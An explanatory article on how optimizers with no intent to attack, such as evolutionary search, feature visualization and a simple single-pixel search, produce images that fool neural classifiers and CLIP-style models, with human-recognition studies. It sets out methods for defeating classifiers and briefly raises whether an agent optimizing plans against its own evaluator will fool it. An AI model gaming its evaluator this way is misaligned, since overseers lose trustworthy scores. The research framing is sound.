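# How optimizers with no intent to attack produce inputs that fool neural classifiers

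## Classifiers, optimized inputs and the role of the attacker

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, or classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. They do well on ordinary photographs, but they have a weakness that researchers have studied closely since 2013. A computer search can find pictures that a classifier puts in the wrong class with near certainty. Some of these look to people like television static or abstract patterns. A fooling image is a picture that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence but that people do not recognize as that class.

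Much of the writing on this subject comes from computer security, where an attacker wants the classifier to fail, for example to get past a face-recognition gate or slip a malicious file past a scanner. But a search with no hostile purpose can produce the same kind of input just by trying to raise the classifier's score. Whether the lack of hostile intent matters depends on how the search works and on the meaning of "adversarial", which researchers use in more than one way.

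### From pixels to confidences

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection for testing classifiers, is a 28-by-28 grid of grey values, or 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608. A neural classifier passes the list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, so a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, outputs 1,000 logits.

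Logits can be negative and have no natural scale. A formula called softmax turns them into confidences, which are probabilities between 0 and 100%. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its confidence is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A network with only three classes, starfish, baseball and remote control, might output logits of 4, 2 and 1 for a picture. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives confidences of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

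The confidences add up to 100% for any picture, even one that shows no object. The closest this network can come to "none of these" is to produce three equal logits, which give each class 33.3%. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) write that one would want a nearly even spread for a degenerate input. They also mention an older remedy, an extra output for a "rubbish class", which standard classifiers lack.

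Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. If the starfish logit rises from 4 to 10, the confidence in "starfish" rises to 99.95%. The confidence also reaches 99.95% if the starfish logit stays at 4 and the other two fall to −4 and −5. So the confidence in "starfish" can rise without the picture gaining any of the features that the network associates with starfish. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized logits for this reason. They also tried maximizing confidences, and found the resulting pictures less visually distinct. "Score" can mean either a logit or a confidence, and the difference sometimes matters.

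### Holding the network fixed and changing the picture

Training keeps the pictures as they are and adjusts the weights until the scores come out right. One can do the reverse: freeze the weights and adjust the picture. In symbols, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_c(x)$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the score that the network gives picture $x$ for class $c$, and "arg max" means the $x$ at which that score is highest. Nothing in the formula restricts $x$ to photographs. It ranges over every possible grid of pixel values, and nearly all such grids look like static. Simonyan and colleagues added a penalty on large pixel values, and what they found was a local optimum, a picture that no small change improves.

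The usual tool for the climb is the input gradient, written $\nabla_x f_c(x)$. It is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that value goes up slightly. Suppose a classifier saw only two pixels and its logit were $3x_1 - 2x_2$. The input gradient would be (3, −2), meaning that the fastest way to raise the score is to brighten the first pixel and darken the second, in proportion 3 to 2. In a deep network the gradient differs from picture to picture, so the search takes a small step,

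$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x f_c(x)$$

with $\eta$ setting the step size, and then computes the gradient afresh. This is cheap. Backpropagation, the algorithm that finds the gradient for the weights during training, finds the gradient for the pixels in a single backward pass.

A search can also work without gradients, by changing pixels at random and keeping the changes that raise the score. This takes many more tries but needs only the network's score.

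### The first adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from a picture $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network output $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

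Here $f$ is the label the network chooses, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the legal range. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, the team instead minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label $l$, which falls as the network's confidence in $l$ rises. They adjusted the weighting to find a small change that flipped the label.

The method worked for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In their examples for AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, the altered photographs look the same as the originals, but the network labels every altered one "ostrich". On average, each pixel changed by about 0.65% of the brightness range.

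The networks tolerated large random disturbances better than small optimized ones. In a comparison on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimized changes of roughly 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The errors depended much more on the direction of the change than on its size, and random sampling almost never finds that direction.

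Szegedy and colleagues wanted to find the "blind spots" of neural networks, not to attack them. They compared their method to hard-negative mining, a routine practice in which engineers collect the examples a model gets wrong and train on them.

### With or without an attacker

The definition of adversarial examples later came to include an attacker. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines them as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow prefers this wording, though he concedes that the field has no standard definition. He says that he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper.

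Under Goodfellow's definition, an adversarial input need not be a slightly altered copy of another input. He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material", because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. The attack also need not succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, conclude more generally that an input is adversarial because of who supplied it and need not have any special properties.

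Other papers also describe these inputs by their purpose but are vague about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes inputs "specifically designed to force" errors. *SoK* (2024), a systematization of the research, describes inputs "specifically crafted" to cause a wrong answer and, unlike Goodfellow, requires them to succeed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) again describes small changes to a natural input, made "with the goal of" producing a wrong output.

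The other family of definitions does not require a purpose. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior, although the main text describes making one as an attack. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) mixes the two families. It states in prose that an intention is required, but its formal definition is a minimization much like the one from 2013, with no symbol for intention. Under that formal definition, any procedure that solves the minimization produces an adversarial example, regardless of who runs it or why.

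These definitions don't require a purpose, but they still assume that the input is a modified version of an existing picture. Goodfellow reports that usage has moved away from that assumption. Without it, the term in its widest sense means an input that a model gets wrong because a search optimized the input against that model.

Fooling images evolved by random mutation and selection for a high score clearly fit this reading. Whether they fit the attacker definition is open to dispute. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who made the best-known ones, write in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) that they had hoped for recognizable pictures, but their methods section also describes a test for false positives on unrecognizable ones. Surveys classify such images differently. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists them under "false positive attacks". Goodfellow and colleagues treat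 them as a related concept with its own name, rubbish class examples. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) calls the two concepts "orthogonal".

Part of this disagreement has little to do with intent. The 2023 survey contrasts minimal changes to real data with inputs that no human could recognize, a distinction that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *SoK* has a separate word, "grounded", for adversarial examples made from a benign sample, which keeps an example's starting point separate from its purpose. Arguably everyone should make the same separation.

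The distinction matters in European law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, and according to Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, it puts unintentional causes of error under "robustness" and deliberate ones under "cybersecurity". A system must be "as resilient as possible" against unintentional causes but only "resilient" against attacks, which Nolte and colleagues attribute to the provider's greater control over accidents. If their reading is right, the same fooling image could fall under one paragraph of the article when a developer's own search produces it and under another when an intruder submits it.

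### Three meanings of intent

"Intent" can refer to three different facts about a search, and a search can be adversarial in one respect but not in the others.

An optimizer's intent can mean the purpose of the people who run it. Counterfactual explanations, for example, show a user what would have to change in an input for a model to decide differently. The 2023 survey describes them as close relatives of adversarial examples, used to interpret the model instead of deceiving it. The two can be computed in almost the same way. The purpose matters for blame and for law, but the optimizer has no access to it.

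The objective also differs. The 2013 search built error into its objective, because the label $l$ was wrong for the starting picture and the penalty on the size of $r$ kept the picture looking like what it was. Without the starting picture and the penalty, the search only tries to raise the score for $l$. That is $\arg\max_x f_c(x)$ again, which makes no reference to error. A good picture of an ostrich would satisfy it as well as static would if their scores were equal.

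The last is whether the searching system represents the evaluator's errors and aims at them. Goodfellow did when he photographed the apple, because he had an idea of what would confuse a vision model and acted on it. Gradient ascent does not represent errors. The input gradient gives the direction in which the score rises, but it does not indicate whether moving in that direction makes the image more or less like an ostrich. Even the 2013 search did not represent error in this sense, because the experimenters supplied the wrong label and the program only carried out the numerical optimization.

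A non-adversarial optimizer is a search that raises a model's score for some purpose other than making the model err. Gilmer and colleagues insist on an attacker, but they also give a reason to expect trouble from such searches when they describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law. This law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it, whether or not they intend an attack.

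Three kinds of search can test whether an optimizer produces fooling images without any intent to attack. In image evolution, a program mutates pictures at random and keeps those that a classifier scores higher. In feature visualization, researchers follow the input gradient to a picture that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, to see what that part responds to. In classifier guidance, a diffusion model produces an image by removing noise step by step, and the input gradient of a classifier adjusts each step, although the classifier may be unsuited to scoring half-noisy pictures. All three have uses in which nobody wants an error. Each has a score as its objective, and none represents the classifier's mistakes. If they produce fooling images anyway, the next question is whether an agent that searches for plans its own evaluator rates highly is any safer for having no wish to deceive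 that evaluator.

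## Images evolved to raise a classifier's confidence

Image evolution searches without gradients, using only the classifier's confidences. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues ran such a search against two networks that were good for their time. LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, misclassified 0.94% of its test digits. AlexNet's top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs, a reasonable error rate for a choice among 1,000 classes.

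The researchers hoped that people would recognize the evolved images too. The images instead became the standard examples of fooling images, although later studies dispute how meaningless they are.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies and discards those that score worse on a fitness function. Here, a picture's fitness for a class was the network's confidence in that class. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence over ten crops of the picture (the centre, the four corners and the mirror image of each), so a pattern had to keep its score when shifted slightly.

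The obvious method would be a separate search for each class. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites", which searches for all the classes at once. The archive has one slot per class, and each slot holds the highest-scoring picture so far for that class. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a picture at random from the archive.
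2. Make a copy of it with random changes, called mutations.
3. Have the network compute the copy's confidence for every class.
4. Wherever the copy beats the current champion of a class, put the copy in that slot.

A mutated copy of the best "baseball" image so far can therefore replace the current best image for "quilt", and its descendants can do the same in other classes. Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results but less efficiently.

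The search was short, with 2,000 or 8,000 evaluations per class in the original ImageNet runs, depending on how the program represented the pictures. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), who repeated the experiment in *SPOOF*, calculated these figures by multiplying the population size by the number of generations and dividing by the 1,000 classes.

### Two ways to represent a picture

The representation of a picture, its encoding, decides what a mutation can change. Nguyen and colleagues tried two.

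The direct encoding is a list of pixel values, which for an ImageNet picture are the hue, saturation and brightness of each pixel. Every value starts as random noise and mutates independently. Each value initially has a 10% chance of changing in each copy, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. An ImageNet picture has 196,608 values, so from generation 15,000 onwards a copy receives fewer than one change on average. The last quarter of a 20,000-generation run could therefore hardly alter the picture.

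The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. This is a small network that paints the picture: it takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs the pixel's colour. Its nodes apply simple functions such as a sine or a Gaussian (a bell curve). A minimal CPPN for a grey picture might compute

$$v(x, y) = \sin(ay) + e^{-(bx)^2}$$

where $v$ is the brightness at position $(x, y)$. The sine produces horizontal stripes, and the Gaussian adds a bright vertical band down the middle. A mutation that changes $a$ alters the spacing of all the stripes at once. With the direct encoding, the same alteration would take thousands of coordinated mutations. Evolution also adds nodes and connections to the CPPN over time, so simple patterns come before complicated ones. The resulting pictures tend to have symmetry and repetition, as many natural and man-made objects do.

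### Why recognizable pictures seemed likely

People had already bred recognizable pictures with this encoding on Picbreeder, a website that shows visitors a set of CPPN pictures and mutates the ones they select. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues stress that users could also continue evolving pictures that others had shared. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 pictures by more than 1,000 users over seven years. Among them are a parrot, a dolphin, an apple, a car and a skull. When Nguyen and colleagues gave a selection of these pictures to an ImageNet network, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen.

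In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to re-evolve six Picbreeder pictures with the same software, but rewarded resemblance to the target instead of human interest. The runs reproduced simple targets with much larger CPPNs than necessary and never reproduced the more complex ones. Picbreeder's users had evolved the skull in only 74 generations, by way of pictures that look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. A search that rewarded likeness to a skull would not have favored any of these pictures.

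The difficulty of reaching a fixed target with CPPNs does not explain why the later search failed to find recognizable pictures. That difficulty would have left the search with low scores. Woolley and Stanley's runs did fall short of their objective, but many of Nguyen and colleagues' runs reached almost perfect confidence with pictures that did not resemble the target class.

### What the search found

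On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognizable images that the classifier labeled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. Runs with CPPNs took only a few generations. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% for both encodings.

The directly encoded pictures look like static. The CPPN pictures have more structure, and some of it recurs from run to run. Pictures for "1" tend to contain vertical bars, and pictures for "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The patterns for "3" and "8" often resemble each other, perhaps because an 8 can be drawn as a 3 joined to its mirror image.

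Nguyen and colleagues thought LeNet might have been unusually easy to fool because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so they also evolved images for a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million. The direct encoding did much worse on this network, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it still produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

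On the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, the network's median confidence in its top guess was 60.3%. The median was 86.7% when the guess was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. The typical CPPN picture therefore scored about as high as a photograph that the network classified correctly. This comparison somewhat favors the evolved pictures, since each is the best of thousands of attempts and nobody selected the photographs for their scores. Still, a simple confidence threshold would not work as a filter, because any threshold that rejected most of the evolved pictures would also reject most of the photographs.

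### Stitching without a baseball

Many of the CPPN pictures contain some features of their class. The "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue, the "baseball" has red stitches on a pale background, and the "remote control" is covered in rows of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues call such features discriminative, meaning that they distinguish a class from the others in ImageNet. A picture can have the discriminative features of a baseball without the features that baseballs share with other things, such as being a round object in a scene.

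The pictures often repeat these features many times. To test whether the repetition raised the score or was only a by-product of the encoding, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. Confidence fell slightly in many pictures, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. They conclude that the network had learned local features more than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned how many buttons a remote control has should be less confident when a picture shows far too many. The drops were small and the test covered only selected pictures, so it supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it.

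The search had trouble with ImageNet's many dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet contains far more pictures of dogs and cats than of most other things, so the network may have learned them better and be harder to fool. Or the low scores may come from softmax, which makes similar classes compete. Suppose a pattern raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" to 10 but also raises "Blenheim spaniel" to 9.5. Even if all the other logits are negligible, the confidence in "Japanese spaniel" is only about 62%. To raise it further, the search must find a feature that Japanese spaniels have and Blenheim spaniels lack.

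If better training is the cause, more data should make networks harder to fool. But if the cause is competition between breeds, the network might still assign almost all its confidence to small dogs, and only its confidence in any single breed would be low. Nguyen and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

Different runs also produced different patterns for the same class, while related classes within a run often shared a pattern. One kind of image scored highly for three types of lizard, and another for three types of toy dog. Evidently, many patterns can score highly for a class, and a run tends to keep producing the same one.

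### Transfer to other networks

If an evolved image matched only chance features of one network's weights, a second network should give it an unrelated label. With 1,000 classes, the two networks would agree on about one image in 1,000.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and evolved 1,000 CPPN pictures for each. On average, the other network gave 64.4% of the pictures the same top label, but both networks had 99% confidence in that label for only 6.1% of the pictures. Where the labels matched, the network used to evolve the picture was more confident in 96.6% of cases. For two MNIST networks, the labels matched for 46.0% of the pictures, and both networks had 99% confidence in the label for 27.3% of all the pictures.

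Transfer was weaker between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the pictures evolved on GoogLeNet, a newer ImageNet network, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Both figures are far above chance, so part of what the search finds is common to networks trained on the same photographs, though the rest is specific to one network. The search still found high-confidence pictures for many classes when run against an average over three architectures.

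In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) measured how often a different kind of unrecognizable image transfers between networks. His gradient-based method turns a real picture into coloured noise while preserving one network's original label. A second network assigned the same label to about 97% of such images on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 10% on ImageNet. For both kinds of image, then, a high score from one network trained on photographs is a poor guide to the label another will assign.

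### Can people read the pictures?

Nguyen and colleagues call their pictures "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they also show some that do resemble their class, such as a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a bagel and a strawberry. They entered a selection in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming that accepted 35.5% of submissions. The jury accepted the pictures and gave them an award, and the university's art museum displayed them. This is evidence that the pictures are interesting to look at, but it doesn't show that anyone could see a starfish in them.

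In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed online participants pictures that had fooled a neural network, told them that a machine had given each one a surprising label, and asked them to guess the label. In the easiest version, about 200 people saw 48 CPPN pictures, each with the network's label and one drawn at random from the labels of the other pictures. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For 45 of the 48 pictures, most people picked the network's label.

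That could just mean that people match an orange blob to "bagel" rather than "pinwheel" because bagels are roughly orange. So Zhou and Firestone made the choice harder by replacing the random label with the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the "bagel" picture. Even then, 91% of participants picked the first choice more often than not. When all 48 labels were displayed at once, 88% of participants beat chance, and 90% did when asked "What is this?" without any mention of the machine.

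Zhou and Firestone also tested eight of the directly encoded pictures, which look like television static. Participants saw a label with five photographs of the object and chose the static picture that fitted it best. 81% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone note that some of these pictures contain a small object-like patch, often near the centre, that is noticeable only on close inspection.

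Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. They calculate that about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing under this rule. The figure of 88% is well above that, but it obscures how little agreement there was. Of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels, none matched the network on as many as half the pictures.

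Dujmović and colleagues therefore recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which a person and the network agreed, and ran new experiments. The table gives the main results for evolved ImageNet pictures.

| Study | Task | Chance | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% |
| Zhou and Firestone | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% |
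| Zhou and Firestone | Guess the network's label from 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Zhou and Firestone | "What is this?", 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Zhou and Firestone | Match a label to one of 8 static pictures | 12.5% | 29.0% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Network's label and 3 random ones | 25% | 49.8% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Network's label and 3 lookalikes | 25% | 28.5% |

People agreed with the network only 10% of the time on average, though that is nearly five times chance. A few pictures, such as the chain-link fence, simply depict their class, but for 21 of the 48, agreement was at or below chance.

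The last two rows come from an experiment that tested whether people recognize the object or only rule out bad options. Dujmović and colleagues showed 100 people ten of the pictures and asked them to choose between the network's label and alternatives that shared a visible feature with the picture. For example, the network labels a picture of a bright orange curve "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, choosing from 1,000 classes. The alternatives people saw were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also contain such a curve. People's agreement with the network fell almost to chance. Another 100 people, who saw the same pictures with random alternatives, agreed with the network about half the time.

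Another experiment varied the pictures and kept the random alternative labels. The evolutionary runs had produced five pictures for each class, and a preliminary group chose the most and least typical of them. New participants did much better than chance on the most typical pictures and worse than chance on the least typical, though the network was equally confident in both. A third comparison used ten labels, so chance was 10%. Participants agreed with the network on 26% of the ImageNet pictures. On the MNIST pictures, agreement was only slightly above chance with CPPNs and exactly at chance with the direct encoding.

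Dujmović and colleagues looked for evolved pictures that fool networks in general. From 10,000 candidates they selected 20 that at least nine of ten ImageNet networks put in the same class with high confidence. People did not find these pictures easier to classify, as they should have if the pictures captured something essential about a class. With lookalike labels, two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the first author had removed any candidates that were simply good pictures of their class, and the researchers had picked labels to make the choice hard.

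The two groups disagree less about the data than about how to describe it. Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that their participants probably did not recognize most of the objects. They compare the pictures to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A classifier's output cannot capture that difference because it only divides confidence among a fixed set of labels, and the participants also had to choose from a list. Dujmović and colleagues accept that many pictures contain visible features of the class, but deny that these features are enough to identify it.

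"Meaningless" is therefore too strong a word for many of the CPPN pictures, though it roughly fits the MNIST static. Most of the pictures still count as fooling images, because a person who can guess "volcano" only from a short list of unrelated labels has not recognized a volcano. The chain-link fence is an exception because the network labelled it correctly, even though the same search produced it and the other pictures.

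### Transformers and a simpler search

AlexNet dates from 2012, and later networks might be harder to fool. Gupta and colleagues ran both encodings again on AlexNet, on ResNet-50 (a much deeper network of the same general type) and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them with the architecture used in language models. They used the original budgets and then an extended one of 50,000 evaluations per class. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

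| Classifier | Direct, original | Direct, extended | CPPN, original | CPPN, extended | Single-pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 51.6% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 92.4% | 99.6% |

In the extended runs, which had a larger budget, static reached 99.9% confidence on AlexNet. The 2014 results had made static seem a poor way to fool an ImageNet network, mostly because the original search stopped too early.

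The transformer, ViT-B/16, was the most recent of the three models but the easiest to fool with static. With the original budget, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of 95.1% on ViT-B/16, compared with 25.9% on AlexNet. With the extended budget, ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with either encoding. Gupta and colleagues infer that high-confidence solutions for the transformer are especially common among noisy images, but this restates the finding more than it explains it.

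The last column shows a still simpler search, which they call SPOOF, that uses no population or archive. It starts from a black picture, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if the confidence rises. After 50,000 tries per class, it reached a median confidence of 96.9% or more on all three networks, having changed less than 4% of the picture. On ViT-B/16, the median passed 95% after 13,700 tries. The resulting pictures look like scattered coloured dots on black. Gupta and colleagues measured confidence and not human recognition, but there is little in these pictures for anyone to recognize.

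The repetition is also nearly a controlled test of whether the experimenters' purpose matters. Nguyen and colleagues hoped for recognizable pictures, while Gupta and colleagues called the same procedure a "fooling attack" and wanted it to succeed. On AlexNet, with the original settings, the median confidences were 88.1% and 21.6% in 2014 and 90.8% and 25.9% in 2025. The change of purpose made no visible difference, as expected, because neither the loop nor the fitness function includes the experimenters' purpose.

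### Models that score captions

Many newer vision systems do not have a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a model from 2021, takes an image and a caption and scores how well they fit. It turns the image $x$ into a vector $g(x)$ and the caption $c$ into a vector $f(c)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\| \, \|f(c)\|}$$

A perfect match would score 1, but in practice even well-matched images and captions score only about 0.3. One image can in principle score highly for any number of captions because, unlike class probabilities under softmax, the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

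Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for images that do exactly this. For a set of captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ they maximized the lowest of the scores,

$$\max_x \min_k s(x, c_k)$$

so that an image could not succeed by fitting a few captions very well and ignoring the others. One of their methods was evolutionary. It did not mutate pixels. It searched over 7,056 numbers that the decoder of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, turns into a picture. The algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of random candidates, scores them and shifts the next batch towards the better ones.

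The evolved image scored between 0.32 and 0.38 for the titles of ten famous paintings, which were used as captions. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, and Freiberger and colleagues report that the evolved image outscored all of them. In a test with 25 ImageNet classes, a single evolved image outscored 97.9% of the real photographs of those classes. It also outscored, on average, 74% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, whose captions it had not been optimized for. Versions made with gradients scored higher, and the same approach worked on BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same type.

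Unlike the 2014 search, this one had an objective that almost no image could satisfy without the classifier making an error, even though the objective did not mention error. A good picture of a starfish would satisfy a search for "starfish", but it is hard to think of a picture that really does fit "Guernica" better than *Guernica* and "Mona Lisa" better than the *Mona Lisa*.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) evolved images to make pairs of classifiers disagree. They used four adversarially trained classifiers (networks trained on inputs perturbed to make them err), two of them transformers. For each pair, they evolved images that one network would confidently call, say, a lion and the other a race car. Earlier searches of this kind searched over pixels and often produced unrecognizable images. Reznik and colleagues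 instead evolved the input of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, so the results look more like objects. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 images.

The four networks agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The design forces the average over all four to be 50%, because the two networks shown each image always give opposite answers, so a person who disagrees with one agrees with the other. The individual figures still show that none of the four reliably agreed with people. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So even when a generator keeps the images interpretable and the classifiers have had adversarial training, a search can find images that people sort fairly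 consistently and classifiers sort differently.

### Picbreeder with a model in place of the visitors

*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with Gemini 2.5, a multimodal model from Google, in place of the human visitors. The model looks at a grid of CPPN pictures and chooses which to breed, as people did on the original site, and it can continue from pictures that earlier sessions published. The purpose was to study creativity, and nobody was trying to make the model err.

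Some of the results are recognizable, such as a car that evolved by way of pictures the model titled "Chrome Bird" and "Vintage Hood Ornament". Others are odd. In one long run, a fresh copy of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5, and every picture on the leaderboard was a soda-can lid seen from above, with an average of 5.00. In a run with 1,000 separate agents, dense high-frequency patterns with no clear subject kept recurring. Earle and colleagues liken these patterns to the fooling images of 2014 and take them as a reminder that textures can satisfy a model's preferences as easily as objects can.

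The parallel is loose because Gemini was choosing pictures to breed from, not maximizing its confidence in a class. That less specific goal may be why the archive also contains cars, foxes and skulls.

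## Feature visualization without constraints

Unlike image evolution, feature visualization uses the input gradient to build a picture that activates the part of the network researchers want to understand. This part, called a unit, can be a single neuron, a channel (one filter applied at every position in the picture) or the logit of a class. Researchers can also look up the photographs that activate the unit most, but photographs contain many things at once. If the top photographs all show dogs on grass, the unit may respond to the dogs or to the grass. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that building a picture from scratch separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it.

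The method, called activation maximization, is gradient ascent on the unit's activation $a(x)$. The program starts from random noise or an average photograph and repeats

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla a(x)$$

until the activation stops rising. For a unit that responds to wheels, one might expect a wheel to appear.

### From small patches to photographs

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) with one constraint. After each step, they rescaled the picture so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the average in the dataset. Without such a limit, the problem may have no solution. For example, a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, so doubling the contrast of $x$ doubles the sum, and the search could go on forever. With the norm fixed at $\rho$, the best picture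 is $\rho \, w / \|w\|$, which is the unit's own filter.

Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. They tried nine random starting points for each unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. Units in the third layer produced shapes resembling digits for the digit dataset and corners for the natural scenes. The researchers were surprised that such a complicated function seemed to have one dominant peak. This was no longer the case with 20-by-20-pixel patches, and they suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple.

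Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class logits of an ImageNet network. They started from an all-zero picture, which represented the average photograph for their network, and subtracted a penalty $\lambda \|x\|^2$ from the logit. The resulting pictures contain recognizable fragments, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often repeated across the frame.

Simonyan and colleagues did not report how confident the network was in these pictures, so Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar search to find out. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, followed the gradient of the confidence instead of that of the logit, and dropped the penalty. The search quickly reached 99.99% confidence with pictures that were mostly unrecognizable. With a penalty restored, the pictures were more recognizable and the average confidence fell to 98.6%. With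 heavier smoothing, some pictures were even clearer, but many classes never reached 99%.

The two teams had different aims, but as with image evolution, a researcher's aim affects the search only through what is in the program, in this case the score and the penalty. A researcher who wanted a picture of a fox but left out the penalty would also get a fooling image.

### High-frequency patterns

The unconstrained pictures are typically full of high-frequency patterns, which alternate between light and dark every few pixels. Olah and colleagues found these patterns on GoogLeNet even with a carefully tuned step size. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects also appears, but the noise dominates. They call the result a kind of optical illusion for neural networks and consider it closely related to adversarial examples.

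Part of the cause is the way convolutional networks shrink a picture as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution slides a small filter across its input, skipping positions. A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3 of a row, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall into two of these windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall into only one. Backpropagation computes the gradient at each pixel by adding up the contributions from all the windows that contain it. If the contributions are equal, the gradient along the row alternates between 1 and 2, and in two dimensions it forms a grid of 1s, 2s and 4s. Every step of the search adds some of this grid to the picture, whatever the unit responds to.

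Pooling has a similar effect. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small block, so, as Simonyan and colleagues show, the gradient flows back only to the position that held that value. With two-by-two blocks, one position in four receives the whole gradient.

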